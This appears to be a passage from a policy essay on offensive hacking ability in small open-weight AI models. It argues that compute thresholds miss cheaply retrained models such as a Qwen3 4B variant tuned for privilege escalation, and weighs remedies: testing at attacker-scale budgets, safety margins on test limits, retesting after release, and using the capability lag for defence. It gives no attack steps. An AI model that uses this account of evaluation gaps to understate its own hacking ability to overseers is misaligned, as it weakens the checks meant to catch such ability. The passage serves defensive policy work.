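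Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much either. A threshold of 10^24 operations would cover Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but miss Qwen3 4B, the model the TU Wien team made so effective at privilege escalation. A threshold of 5 × 10^23 would cover both, along with many harmless models, but it would still miss the retraining that gave Qwen3 4B this skill, because that took little compute. Compute can't separate dangerous small models from harmless ones, because the two may have had almost identical training.

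People still disagree about whether this gap matters. If frontier models always reach a dangerous ability well before small ones, regulators can learn about it from those models and have time to prepare. But an attack may be the first public evidence of the ability if small models can reach it by a cheap method that nobody is monitoring.

### Testing at several budgets

The most direct remedy is to test small models with the tools and budgets an attacker would have. McFadyen and colleagues and the Princeton team both recommend something like this. At the speed of the 27B model's firmware runs, a 50-million-token attempt takes about three hours on one gaming card, so ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench puzzles would take about 1,250 card-hours. That would cost less than $6,000 even at the price the Princeton team paid for a much faster chip. Skilled staff to set up the tests and read the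 transcripts would probably cost more.

The main objection to requiring a fixed testing budget is that there is no obvious place to stop. Scores often keep rising slowly as budgets grow, and a tester with a few thousand dollars can't reproduce what thousands of users will try over several years. A required budget would at least make results comparable, and scores still rising when it ran out would be a warning. But the duty to test would fall on the original developer, who has no control over people who later retrain the model.

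### Safety margins

A test gives only a lower bound on a model's capability, so a developer could set its limit below the level it considers dangerous. Google DeepMind does this with alert thresholds, which prompt closer attention before a model reaches the full level.

AISI's results give a rough idea of how wide the margin might need to be. Raising the budget twentyfold made one model's time horizon about six times as long. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert three hours, but tests only with the small budget. A sixfold margin would set the limit for that test at half an hour. AISI's model would have exceeded this limit, since its horizon was 40 minutes with the small budget, and it passed three hours with the larger one.

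The objection is that the right margin varies enormously between models. Extra training greatly improved the TU Wien model but barely changed gpt-oss-120b's hacking scores. A margin wide enough for the TU Wien model would hold back many models like gpt-oss-120b, including ones that companies want for checking their own computers in private. If only one developer adopts a wide margin, it also loses users to rivals. Margins seem most defensible for open-weight models, because after release the developer can't correct a margin that was too narrow.

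### Retesting after release

Agent software improves, so a test result goes out of date even if the model doesn't change. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a new assessment once about six months' worth of improvements in such methods had accumulated. The same rule could apply to widely used open models. Each retest would cost about as much as the first test and would also require adapting new agent software to an old model.

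A company can respond to a bad test result for a closed model by adding filters or withdrawing access, but for an open model the result can only serve as a warning. Publishing it may even help attackers learn which model to combine with which type of software. Testers could share the details with defenders first, as security researchers do with software flaws, but a warning sent to thousands of organisations is hard to keep secret.

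It is also unclear who would do the testing. A developer has little reason to keep testing a model it no longer supports or earns money from. A government body such as AISI could do it, although AISI has so far concentrated on open-weight models that might lead the field. Adding one or two popular small models to each round of tests would show whether they are approaching the thresholds and help fill the gap in the evidence on cyber ranges.

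### Using the lag to prepare

The last remedy is to accept that dangerous abilities will eventually reach models anyone can run, and to use the time before that happens to prepare. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that as training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach any given level of ability, but the largest developers benefit too and usually get there first, so their discoveries give everyone else advance notice. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences instead of trying to stop the abilities from spreading.

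Laws that don't cover small models could still help defenders prepare for them. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. If those summaries describe hacking ability clearly, defenders can use them to forecast what models on a home computer may be able to do a year or two later. Anthropic's early access programme for Mythos Preview applied the same idea by giving maintainers time to fix flaws.

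Preparing costs much more than testing. Organisations have to repair or replace old software, and some devices never receive updates. A lag of four to seven months for large open models leaves little time for that. Small models are expected to lag longer, which would leave more time, but that estimate is based mainly on general ability and may not hold for a narrow skill. The TU Wien model came close to Claude Opus 4.7 at privilege escalation in the same year that Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which is sooner than defenders who planned around the general lag would have expected.
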